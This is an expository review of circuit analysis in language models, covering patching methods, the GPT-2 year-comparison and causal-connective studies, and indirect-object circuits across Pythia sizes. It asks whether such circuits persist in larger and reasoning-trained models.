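# Circuit analysis of reasoning, from GPT-2 to larger and reasoning-trained language models

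## What a circuit is and what it would mean for one to persist

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its output. In circuit analysis, a branch of this field, a researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and looks for the few parts of the network responsible for it. Much of this work has used GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, because researchers can feasibly test each of its parts in turn. Current models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and many have had further training that leads them to write out long passages of reasoning before they answer.

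It therefore matters whether the findings from GPT-2 hold in other models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, call this the question of universality. If circuits recur from model to model, work on small models carries over to large ones; otherwise, researchers must repeat it for each model and each task.

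### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

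where $h$ is the running sum so far, $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $f$ is the contribution of its MLP. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of many neurons and transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so it has 144 heads in total.

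After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3.0 makes the higher-scoring token about twenty times as likely as the other. One full computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

Every component adds to the running sum and every later component reads from it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these direct connections, or edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

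### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of this network of components that is enough, by itself, to produce the model's behaviour on one task. To test whether a part is enough, researchers ablate the rest of the network, which means switching it off by overwriting its activity with something uninformative. They can't take ten heads out of a model and run them alone, because the heads still need input from the other components.

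Zero is the obvious choice and often a bad one. Later components may count on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and the model can break for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used averages over similar sentences for this reason. Hanna and colleagues use the activity from a second, "corrupted" prompt. A task, in their sense, comes as pairs of prompts plus a number that measures the behaviour. The clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". To test a circuit, they run the model on the clean prompt but feed every edge outside the circuit with activity from the corrupted one. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is faithful. Their score is

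$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the whole model's performance on clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones, and $m$ what remains with only the circuit intact. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges and a score of at least 0.85. These are conventions, and other studies set the bar elsewhere.

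A faithful circuit can still have parts missing. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence about two people, and found 26 heads involved. Some of these heads take over only when researchers ablate (knock out) the heads that usually do the job. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria: completeness (the circuit and the full model should respond alike when researchers ablate the same parts of both) and minimality (the circuit should have no unnecessary parts). Their own circuit failed the hardest versions of these tests. Later studies seldom test completeness, because doing so requires many ablations.

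Treating a dataset as one "task" also assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. The usual procedure averages over the whole dataset and returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this procedure never checks the assumption and cannot return two circuits if the model uses two.

Researchers also choose which units make up a circuit. Most of the studies discussed so far use whole heads and MLPs. Others use features, which are directions in a model's activity that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. These studies find features using transcoders, which are trained replacements for the MLPs, and draw the result for a single prompt as an attribution graph.

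### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching is the basic tool for finding the parts of a circuit. One possible measure is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and store the activity of every component. The logit difference is 3.0.
2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet". The logit difference is −1.0, so the model now prefers "is".
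3. Run it on "The key on the cabinet" again, but overwrite the output of one head with its stored output from step 1, and let everything after that head recompute. The logit difference comes out at 1.0.

The patch closed 2.0 of the 4.0 gap between the two prompts, so this head recovers half the effect. One then repeats the patch for each remaining head.

Researchers can also do the reverse and copy activity from the corrupted run into the clean run. Restoring a head in the corrupted run shows whether it is enough to bring back some of the behaviour, while corrupting it in the clean run shows whether the model needs it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do the same job, corrupting one changes little, and a researcher who ran only this test would miss both. For the same reason, the fractions of the behaviour recovered by restoring individual heads need not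 add up to one.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Changing "key" to "keys" isolates grammatical number, while replacing "The key on the cabinet" with a random sentence would change many other things as well. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied both the measure and the way of corrupting the input, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of the model matter. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose to do without corrupted prompts and look instead for what stays constant in the model's gradients across paraphrases of one prompt. They have tried this on GPT-2 small and one other model of about the same size.

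Activation patching finds the parts of a circuit but shows little about how they connect, because when one overwrites a head's output, the change spreads to everything downstream. Path patching sends the patched output only to a chosen receiver, while every other component that reads from the head gets the original. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, started with the heads whose output directly affects the logits, then looked for the heads that feed those, and worked backwards to the input.

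### Why large models force an approximation

Each patch requires a forward pass. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small is quick, and patching all 32,491 of its edges is feasible. The total time grows quickly with model size, because a larger model has more parts and each pass takes longer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *AtP*. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron once per position. At a hundred passes a second, testing them all would take about ten months for one pair of prompts.

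Attribution patching replaces all those experiments with an estimate. Training a network already relies on an efficient way to compute gradients, which tell how much the output would change if one nudged each internal number slightly. Attribution patching takes that slope and extrapolates:

$$\text{estimated effect of patching } n = (n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

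Here $n$ is a component's activity and $M$ is the measure, for instance the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the version for edges, multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope of $M$ at the receiver's input.

This linear estimate can be wrong because networks are nonlinear. Suppose a head's output is a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 6 on the corrupted one, and putting the 6 into the clean run lowers the logit difference by 2.0. If the slope at the clean value is −0.2, the estimate is 4 × −0.2 = −0.8, less than half the true effect. If the slope there were zero, the head would look irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in practice, especially where a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, so that a small change to its input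 has almost no effect but a large one has a big effect. They also found cases where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either one makes the estimate of the total badly wrong. Estimates can also be too large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they correlated only weakly with the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice the true size.

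Hanna and colleagues' remedy is to take the slope at several points between the two prompts and average. This is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, EAP-IG. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts as vectors, and $\nabla_v$ is the slope with respect to the receiver's input. (They write it with a loss in place of $M$, which only flips the sign.) The model runs on blends of the two prompts, and five blends are enough. If the five slopes in the invented example were −0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, their average would be −0.46 and the estimate −1.84, close to the true −2.0.

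On a real model, GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's individual estimates were not consistently more accurate than plain EAP's. But EAP-IG ranked the few most important edges better, and its circuits were at least as faithful. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's circuits did not have this problem. On the task of picking the right name, measured by logit difference, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

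A sensible compromise, which Kramár and colleagues recommend, is to use the estimates to choose candidates and then patch those candidates exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also use a small sample of exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. This cut the error by up to 26 percent on single prompts with the same amount of compute, and the method also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters. They warn that better estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit test changes many components together.

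Cost still limits what gets studied. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used EAP-IG on the Pythia models but left out the two largest (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) because including them would have been too expensive. So a circuit from a large model usually rests on weaker evidence than one from GPT-2 small, and some of the difference between the two circuits may come from the method.

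### Reasoning models

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Most language models will write a short one on request, but a reasoning model has been trained further to write a long one, often with plans, checks and changes of course. One kind of further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and becomes more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct ones. Another is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate chains of thought written by another, usually stronger, model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers often combine the two, starting with imitation and then using reinforcement learning. A model's base model is the version that existed before a given round of further training.

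### Three senses of persistence

"The circuit persists" can mean three things. It can mean that the same components, the individual heads and MLPs, still do the work. It can mean that the same roles are still filled, for example that some heads find a repeated word and others copy a name to the output, wherever those heads are in the network. Or it can mean that the model still uses the same algorithm, the sequence of steps from input to answer, regardless of which components carry it out.

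Asking whether a circuit keeps the same components makes sense only when comparing a base model with a further-trained version of it. Further training changes the network's weights but not its layout, so head 5 of layer 9 in one model corresponds to the same head in the other. Researchers can also copy activations from one model into the other, which is called cross-model activation patching. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) did this with a base model and three fine-tuned versions of it, on the task of tracking which object is where. The base model's circuit was still present in all three and worked the same way, with some additional components. The study covered only this task, and none of the three was a reasoning model in the present sense.

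The heads in GPT-2 small have no such counterparts in a model with a different architecture. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. A 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all, and none of them corresponds to head 5 of layer 9 in GPT-2. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary anyway, because shuffling the heads along with their weights would not change what the model computes. Size is not the main obstacle, since most neurons can fail to match even between models of the same size. Rai and colleagues cite a comparison of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, in which between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had a match across all five.

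Across sizes and families, then, one can ask only about roles and algorithms.

Roles are the easier of the two, because researchers can score a head for what it does. Wang and colleagues measured how reliably a head reproduces a name it attends to. Their name-copying heads did so more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for the average head. The same score can be computed in other models. But a head's role alone doesn't determine whether it helps or hurts performance. Tigges and colleagues found heads in Pythia that lower the score of words already in the text, as certain heads in GPT-2 do. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2 because they lower the score of the right name, but they help in Pythia because they lower the score of the wrong one.

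Whether two models share an algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. The standard example is small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face. Researchers had found two circuits for this task, called "clock" and "pizza". Both place the numbers on a circle, but the clock adds the angles, whereas the pizza averages the two points. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a more abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the output is the answer that all the groups have in common. The detailed and abstract descriptions are both correct, so a claim that two models use the same algorithm means little unless it specifies the level of detail.

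Sun and Toneva (2026) try to get around this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by testing whether two models share an algorithm without having to describe it. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a model's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to that of the other model. If the two similarities are about the same, the models count as equivalent and the score approaches 1. On the task of picking the right name, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two. These scores fit what others had found by hand. But the method requires each model's circuit to be known already, so it can't replace the search for one.

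The evidence suggests that counting shared parts is an unreliable way to compare two circuits. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple copying task, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections that seemed special to one group of words also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model the connections that most groups shared gave at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance. Even repeated extractions with the same kind of words gave different circuits. Two circuits with different parts may therefore be two samples of one mechanism, so any difference between a base model and its reasoning version should be compared with the difference between two extractions from the same model. Circuits can also share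 many parts without being interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in GPT-2 small for naming the country a capital belongs to and for naming the category a thing belongs to, and found that 58 percent of the components in either circuit were in both. The category circuit did fairly well on capitals, with a faithfulness of 0.61, but the capitals circuit got only 0.2 on categories.

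### When the model reads its own output

All of this assumes a single forward pass, which takes a prompt and produces the logits for one next token. A chain of thought doesn't fit this assumption because the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text, thousands of times. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected twenty solutions to hard mathematics problems from a distilled version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging 4,208 tokens each.

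One could analyse only the last pass, which produces the answer. The resulting circuit might be faithful but reveal almost nothing about the reasoning. If the model wrote "so the total is 19" two lines earlier, the circuit for the final "19" may be a few heads that copy it. One could instead treat the whole chain as a single network, but with 1,920 heads at 4,208 positions, it would have about eight million head outputs, before counting MLPs or edges. Attribution patching also can't trace effects back through a written token, because choosing a token is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. There is also no obvious corrupted run to use. If one number in the question changes, the model writes a different text of a different length, and it is unclear which positions in the two texts correspond.

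*Query Circuits* (2025) states that all existing methods of circuit discovery deal with single-token outputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes two attempts to extend them to longer outputs. One measures how a patch changes the prediction of each expected token in turn, and the other looks at the output sequence as a whole. Bogdan and colleagues analyze sentences instead of tokens. They cut a chain of thought off before a given sentence, let the model continue a hundred times, and compare the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence stays in. This shows which sentences causally affect the answer, but the attention heads responsible still have to be found.

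Some evidence suggests that this is where reasoning training has its effect. Hu and colleagues report evidence that reasoning models do about as much computation per token as their base models, and that the gains come from producing longer text. They also cite work suggesting that base models already have the basic abilities and that reasoning training teaches them when to use those abilities. If this is right, every one-pass circuit in a model could survive reasoning training unchanged, even if the way the model solves a problem changed a great deal.

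## Comparing years and recognising causes in GPT-2 small

Two studies of GPT-2 small are the starting point for asking whether reasoning circuits persist in larger and reasoning-trained models. One explains how the model picks a plausible end year for a war. The other looks for the parts of the model that respond to cause and effect in sentences with "because" and "so". Although the two are often mentioned together, only the study of years found a circuit and tested it.

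### Picking a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible next token. They filled the template with 120 nouns for things that take time ("war", "dynasty", "pilgrimage") and with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. GPT-2 splits rarer years like 1732 into two tokens, "17" and "32", but encodes common years like 1700 as one. Hanna and colleagues excluded the single-token years so that a two-digit number would always be a natural continuation.

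Their main measure is the probability the model gives to all valid end years minus the probability it gives to all invalid ones. If $YY$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of answer $y$,

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

With a start year of 1732, a model that put 90 percent of its probability on 33 to 99 and 8 percent on 00 to 32 would have a probability difference of 82 percent. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without comparing anything, so a second measure, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, tracks how sharply the probability jumps at the start year. On 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7 percent and a jump of 6.0 percent, and its top answer was valid every time. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because the wars and pilgrimages in its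 training text seldom lasted longer.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Hanna and colleagues corrupted the prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Almost any two-digit number is a valid answer to this. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 will therefore raise the probability of years above 01 when it receives the corrupted prompt. Many of those years are wrong for 1732, so the score drops.

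They then used path patching, working backwards from the logits. At the last token, they patched the direct path from each head and MLP to the logits, one at a time. The largest drops came from MLPs 8 to 11 and from head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9, counting both from zero). The start year is several tokens back, and only attention heads can bring it forward, so they next patched the paths that run through each MLP to find where its input came from. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The full circuit has seven heads and four MLPs.

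To find out what these parts do, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens. They multiplied each component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits, which shows the tokens that the component makes more or less likely. The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the digits "32", and their output raises the token "32" above every other token in the vocabulary, so they copy the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after it, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first fifty of those years, which limits the length of the war. MLP 8 shows no such split between earlier and later years. It acts mainly through the later MLPs, since patching those paths lowered performance by 39 percent, while patching its direct path to the logits lowered it by 14 percent. MLP 10 acts mainly through its direct path, where patching lowered performance by 56 percent, compared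 with 16 percent for its indirect paths.

The comparison is also spread across neurons within each MLP. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, most of which have almost no effect on the task. No single neuron could do the comparison, because its activity only scales one fixed pattern of raised and lowered token scores, and the correct pattern changes with the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly compute "greater than", and adding more makes the comparison sharper.

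How the MLPs get from "32" to "33 and above" is still unclear. The vectors that enter them are ordered by start year and could serve as a number line for comparing years, but Hanna and colleagues found that removing the directions in which this order appears had little effect. Even erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output only lowered the score from 81.7 to 64.7 percent. Rather than use this order, the MLPs might hold something like a lookup table, with a memorised set of later years for each start year.

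### How well the circuit holds up

In the main test, only the paths in the circuit received the real prompt, and the rest of the model received the 01 version. The probability difference was 72.7 percent, which the paper gives as 89.5 percent of the full model's score (dividing the rounded scores gives 89.0). Unlike the faithfulness formula in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, this ratio doesn't subtract the score on corrupted prompts, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The opposite experiment, with the 01 prompt inside the circuit and the real prompt everywhere else, gave −36.6 percent, meaning that the model now gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extended the circuit back to the input by adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads of layer 0, and it still scored 71.5 percent.

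Other methods have found much the same parts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traced a single prompt using features instead of whole components, and the main path again went through head 9.1 to MLP 10. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) searched for heads automatically and found a circuit that scored 0.761, close to the hand-found circuit's 0.768 when most MLPs are not ablated.

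The circuit does worse on stricter tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked three things of it:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt.
- Once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's score should tell nothing about the full model's.
- Every edge should matter more than an edge added at random.

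The circuit failed all three tests. About half of its edges could be removed without making it less faithful. Still, it was more faithful than random circuits, even those containing 90 percent of the model, so it is not an arbitrary selection. Shi and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that corrupting the circuit did more damage than corrupting the entire model. They concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the −36.6 percent figure.

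An average can also hide prompts on which a circuit goes badly wrong. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for such prompts among a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, using the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The worst case for the greater-than circuit was 5.31, compared with 14.64 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for picking the right name. Even in its ten worst cases, the greater-than circuit had the same top answer as the full model. These cases had very late start years, such as 94, where few valid answers remain and the corrupted prompt allows nearly all of them, so one would expect a large distance.

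My reading of all this would be too generous if it stopped at "the circuit is correct".

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that these heads and MLPs produce most of the behaviour, but that some of the listed connections are unnecessary and some relevant information travels outside the listed connections.

### Where else GPT-2 uses it

Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on other prompts. The right-hand column shows how much of GPT-2's performance remains when only the original circuit receives the real prompt.

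| Prompt | What GPT-2 predicts | Performance recovered by the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | Later years (right) | 98.8% |
| A price range for a luxury good, from 1732 dollars to 17 | Higher prices (right) | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | Later years (right) | 67.8%, or 90.3% with MLP 7 and two more heads |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | Later years (wrong) | Over 90% |
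| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | Higher numbers (wrong) | Over 90% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | Repeats 32 (wrong) | GPT-2 uses other parts |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16 | Years on both sides of 32 | GPT-2 uses other parts |

GPT-2's wrong answers are the clearest evidence of when it uses the circuit. When a sentence gives 1732 as the year a war "ended" and leaves the start year to be filled in, GPT-2 runs the same circuit and predicts a later year. When a sentence states outright that 1732 is smaller than a number GPT-2 must supply, the circuit would give a valid answer, but GPT-2 doesn't use it. So the circuit computes "greater than" in a certain kind of sentence, and whether GPT-2 uses it depends on cues that only partly match the meaning. Hanna and colleagues place this somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

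They named larger models as a next step, to see whether the result holds for the models people actually use, and Tigges and colleagues later included the task in their work on Pythia. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for the circuit in a smaller model, DistilGPT-2, which has six layers and was trained to imitate GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 puts 75.0 percent of its probability on valid years, against 85.5 percent for GPT-2 small, and its head 4.1 has nearly the same attention pattern as GPT-2 small's head 9.1 (average correlation 0.945). Accuracy at picking the right name fell much further, from 94.8 percent in GPT-2 small to 35.2 percent in DistilGPT-2.

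Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student model moving the comparison into a shallower layer. A simpler possibility is that head 4.1 is head 9.1 with some further training, since DistilGPT-2 started with a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, and layer 4 of six is about where layer 9 of twelve would end up. They also call 9.1 a "comparison head", whereas in the original account it copies the year and the MLPs do the comparing. They patched heads 0.1 and 1.5, but 1.5 isn't in the original circuit. They acknowledge that nobody has yet traced the whole chain in the smaller model.

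### "Because" and "so"

In *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) studied sentences like "I opened an umbrella because it started raining". They reasoned that people first notice a word such as "because" and then judge whether the two clauses fit together, and they looked for a similar process in GPT-2 small.

For the first step they measured attention. Their templates include "Alice went to [location] because she wanted to [verb] [object]" and "Bob and Chris got work to do so they are [adjective] to [verb]". The published table lists ten, though six of them are identical as printed. For each head, they computed the share of all attention that runs between the cause and the effect:

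$$P_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{one clause}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{other clause}} \alpha_{i,j}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j}}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and the denominator sums over every pair of tokens in the sentence. Attention reaches only backwards, so attention between the clauses always runs from the second to the first. $P_d$ is a similar share for attention involving the word "because" or "so". Heads with a high $P_d$ appeared throughout the network, but were somewhat concentrated in the early layers. Heads with a high $P_c$ were mostly in the first two to three layers, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the model handles causal syntax there.

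That conclusion needs a comparison that the paper doesn't report. In a sentence with two five-token clauses and a connective between them, a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything up to the current token would have a $P_c$ of about 0.26, even though it has nothing to do with causes. Lee and colleagues did write control sentences, with "and" in place of "because" or a random word in place of a sensible one, but they give no figures for how attention differs between these and the causal sentences. Attention also shows only where a head reads from. An intervention is needed to test whether the rest of the model uses what the head copies.

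For the second step, they did intervene. They used about 31,000 sentences from five templates:

- John had to [action] because he is going to the [location].
- Jane will [action] it because John is getting the [object].
- Mary went to the [location] so she wants to [action].
- Nadia will be at the [location] so she will [action].
- Sarah wanted to [action] so Mark decided to get the [object].

The researchers paired each sensible sentence with a version made nonsensical by swapping one word, then used activation patching to see which components accounted for the change in the model's predictions. A few heads in the middle and late layers stood out, and three of them, 11.2, 10.0 and 8.8, mattered in most of the templates. The paper shows this in heat maps but doesn't report what share of the effect the three heads recover together.

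### Influential heads are not yet a circuit

Both teams intervened on the same model, but they can draw very different conclusions. Hanna and colleagues know which components feed which, and they checked that the selected paths nearly reproduce the behaviour when everything else receives misleading input. Lee and colleagues found heads whose activity affects the behaviour, but they didn't trace any edges between the heads or from the heads to the MLPs, and they didn't test whether the heads are enough to produce the behaviour. They fairly describe the work as "initial steps".

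It is also unclear whether the heads respond to the causal relation or only to associated words. In the template "Mary went to the beach so she wants to swim", replacing "beach" with "library" makes "swim" less likely, and patching will pick out any head that carries information from "beach" to the end of the sentence. But "beach" and "swim" often occur together in ordinary text, so a model that had learned only this association and made no use of "so" would give the same result. The obvious control is to make the same swap in "Mary went to the beach and she wants to swim". If the three heads matter just as much there, they are responding to a plausible pair of words rather than to "so". Lee and colleagues used "and" sentences in their attention analysis but report no patching on them.

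Other research on the three heads makes the simpler explanation more likely. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, head 10.0 is one of the name-copying heads and head 11.2 is one of their backups. Most heads of these two kinds also help predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning to reason about. Head 8.8 is one of the heads that carry the start year to MLP 8 in the greater-than circuit. All three heads therefore help bring earlier words forward in other tasks. They could still take part in causal reasoning, which would also require moving words, but their presence is poor evidence of a circuit for it.

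Hanna and colleagues list what a task needs before one can look for its circuit. The model must be able to do the task, or at least behave consistently on it. Right and wrong answers must be clearly distinct, and the model must be able to answer in a single forward pass. The corrupted prompt should differ from the original by only a word or two and be a proper example of the same task with a different right answer. Replacing the year 1732 with 1701 fits this well. A nonsensical sentence has no right answer, so using one as the corrupted prompt shows the effect of a sentence no longer making sense rather than the effect of switching from one cause to another.

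Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, came closer to a proper test by changing the connective while keeping the first clause the same. Their prompts offer two endings, such as "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and ask which one completes "Bob is hungry, so". Replacing "so" with "but" makes the other ending correct, so a model that merely associates "hungry" with "canteen" can't get both right. They used edge attribution patching to find circuits in GPT-2 medium for 13 relations between clauses, including reason ("because") and result ("so"). On average, about 200 edges recovered roughly 90 percent of the full model's preference. The name-picking circuit levelled off at about 50 percent on the same task, and random circuits of 200 edges recovered almost nothing. GPT-2 large gave similar results with fewer edges.

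These results are limited evidence about causal reasoning in GPT-2, for two reasons. First, before Miao and Kan trained the model on their task, it performed near chance, with 46 percent accuracy on the original connectives and 58 percent on the changed ones. Training raised both to 80 percent. The circuits were therefore found in a model trained on the task, and may not exist in the GPT-2 that OpenAI released. Second, "because" and "so" were among the harder cases, with lower faithfulness than the other relations. Even in these cases, knowing which kind of clause follows "because" depends as much on knowledge of language as on understanding causes.

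Lee and colleagues proposed testing ambiguous sentences next and checking whether similar patterns emerge in larger models. Later studies have looked for causal reasoning in such models by other means. Repeating the patching experiment on a larger model would probably turn up some influential heads, as it would for almost any task in which an earlier word matters. But no one could tell whether they were the counterparts of heads 11.2, 10.0 and 8.8, because nobody has shown what those three do for causal sentences. For the year comparison, researchers can look in another model for heads that copy the start year and MLPs that make later years more likely. Before they can ask whether a circuit for causal reasoning persists elsewhere, they need to find one in GPT-2 small that responds to the connective as well as the words around it, and show that it is faithful.

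## Simple tasks in models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

The most detailed evidence that a circuit can persist across model sizes comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had worked out the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and later work looked for the same steps in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models also did the year comparison, but researchers examined it much less closely.

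### The indirect-object circuit

In GPT-2 small, the circuit has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to whatever followed the first "John", which also carries the information that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
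3. Name-copying heads, which most papers call name movers, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads also act at this point, lowering the score of words already in the text.

The algorithm is to find the name that occurs twice and output the other one. A larger model could follow the same algorithm with completely different attention heads.

### The same steps in Pythia

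Tigges and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. EleutherAI saved each model at 154 points during training, so researchers can also see how the circuits form. Besides identifying indirect objects, the tasks were the year comparison, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to continue a sentence like "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

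They measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters but extracted circuits only from models of up to 2.8 billion. To find each circuit, they ranked the model's edges with EAP-IG, then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They limited each circuit to 5 percent of the model's edges.

By the end of training, every model except the smallest, with 70 million parameters, did the tasks about equally well, so a difference between two models' circuits is unlikely to come from one model being better at the task. The tasks also don't require abilities that only the larger models have.

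For indirect objects, Tigges and colleagues went further and tested the algorithm itself. They first traced the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model by path patching, working backwards from the logits as Wang and colleagues had done. They then gave each step a score that they could compute in the other models:

$$\text{step score} = \frac{\text{drop from ablating the heads named in the step}}{\text{drop from ablating everything that could feed the same receiver}}$$

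Suppose ablating everything the name-copying heads receive from earlier heads lowers the logit difference by 3.0, and ablating only what they receive from the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.8. The score for this step is then 1.8/3.0, or 60 percent.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50 percent, and for the final heads (name-copying and copy suppression) they were above 70 percent. Each score is a share of the effect at one step, so when a score is 50 percent, other heads could supply the other half. The larger models evidently rely on the same main steps, but they may also do things that the three-step description leaves out.

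The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in the larger models, so its induction heads have to detect the repetition.

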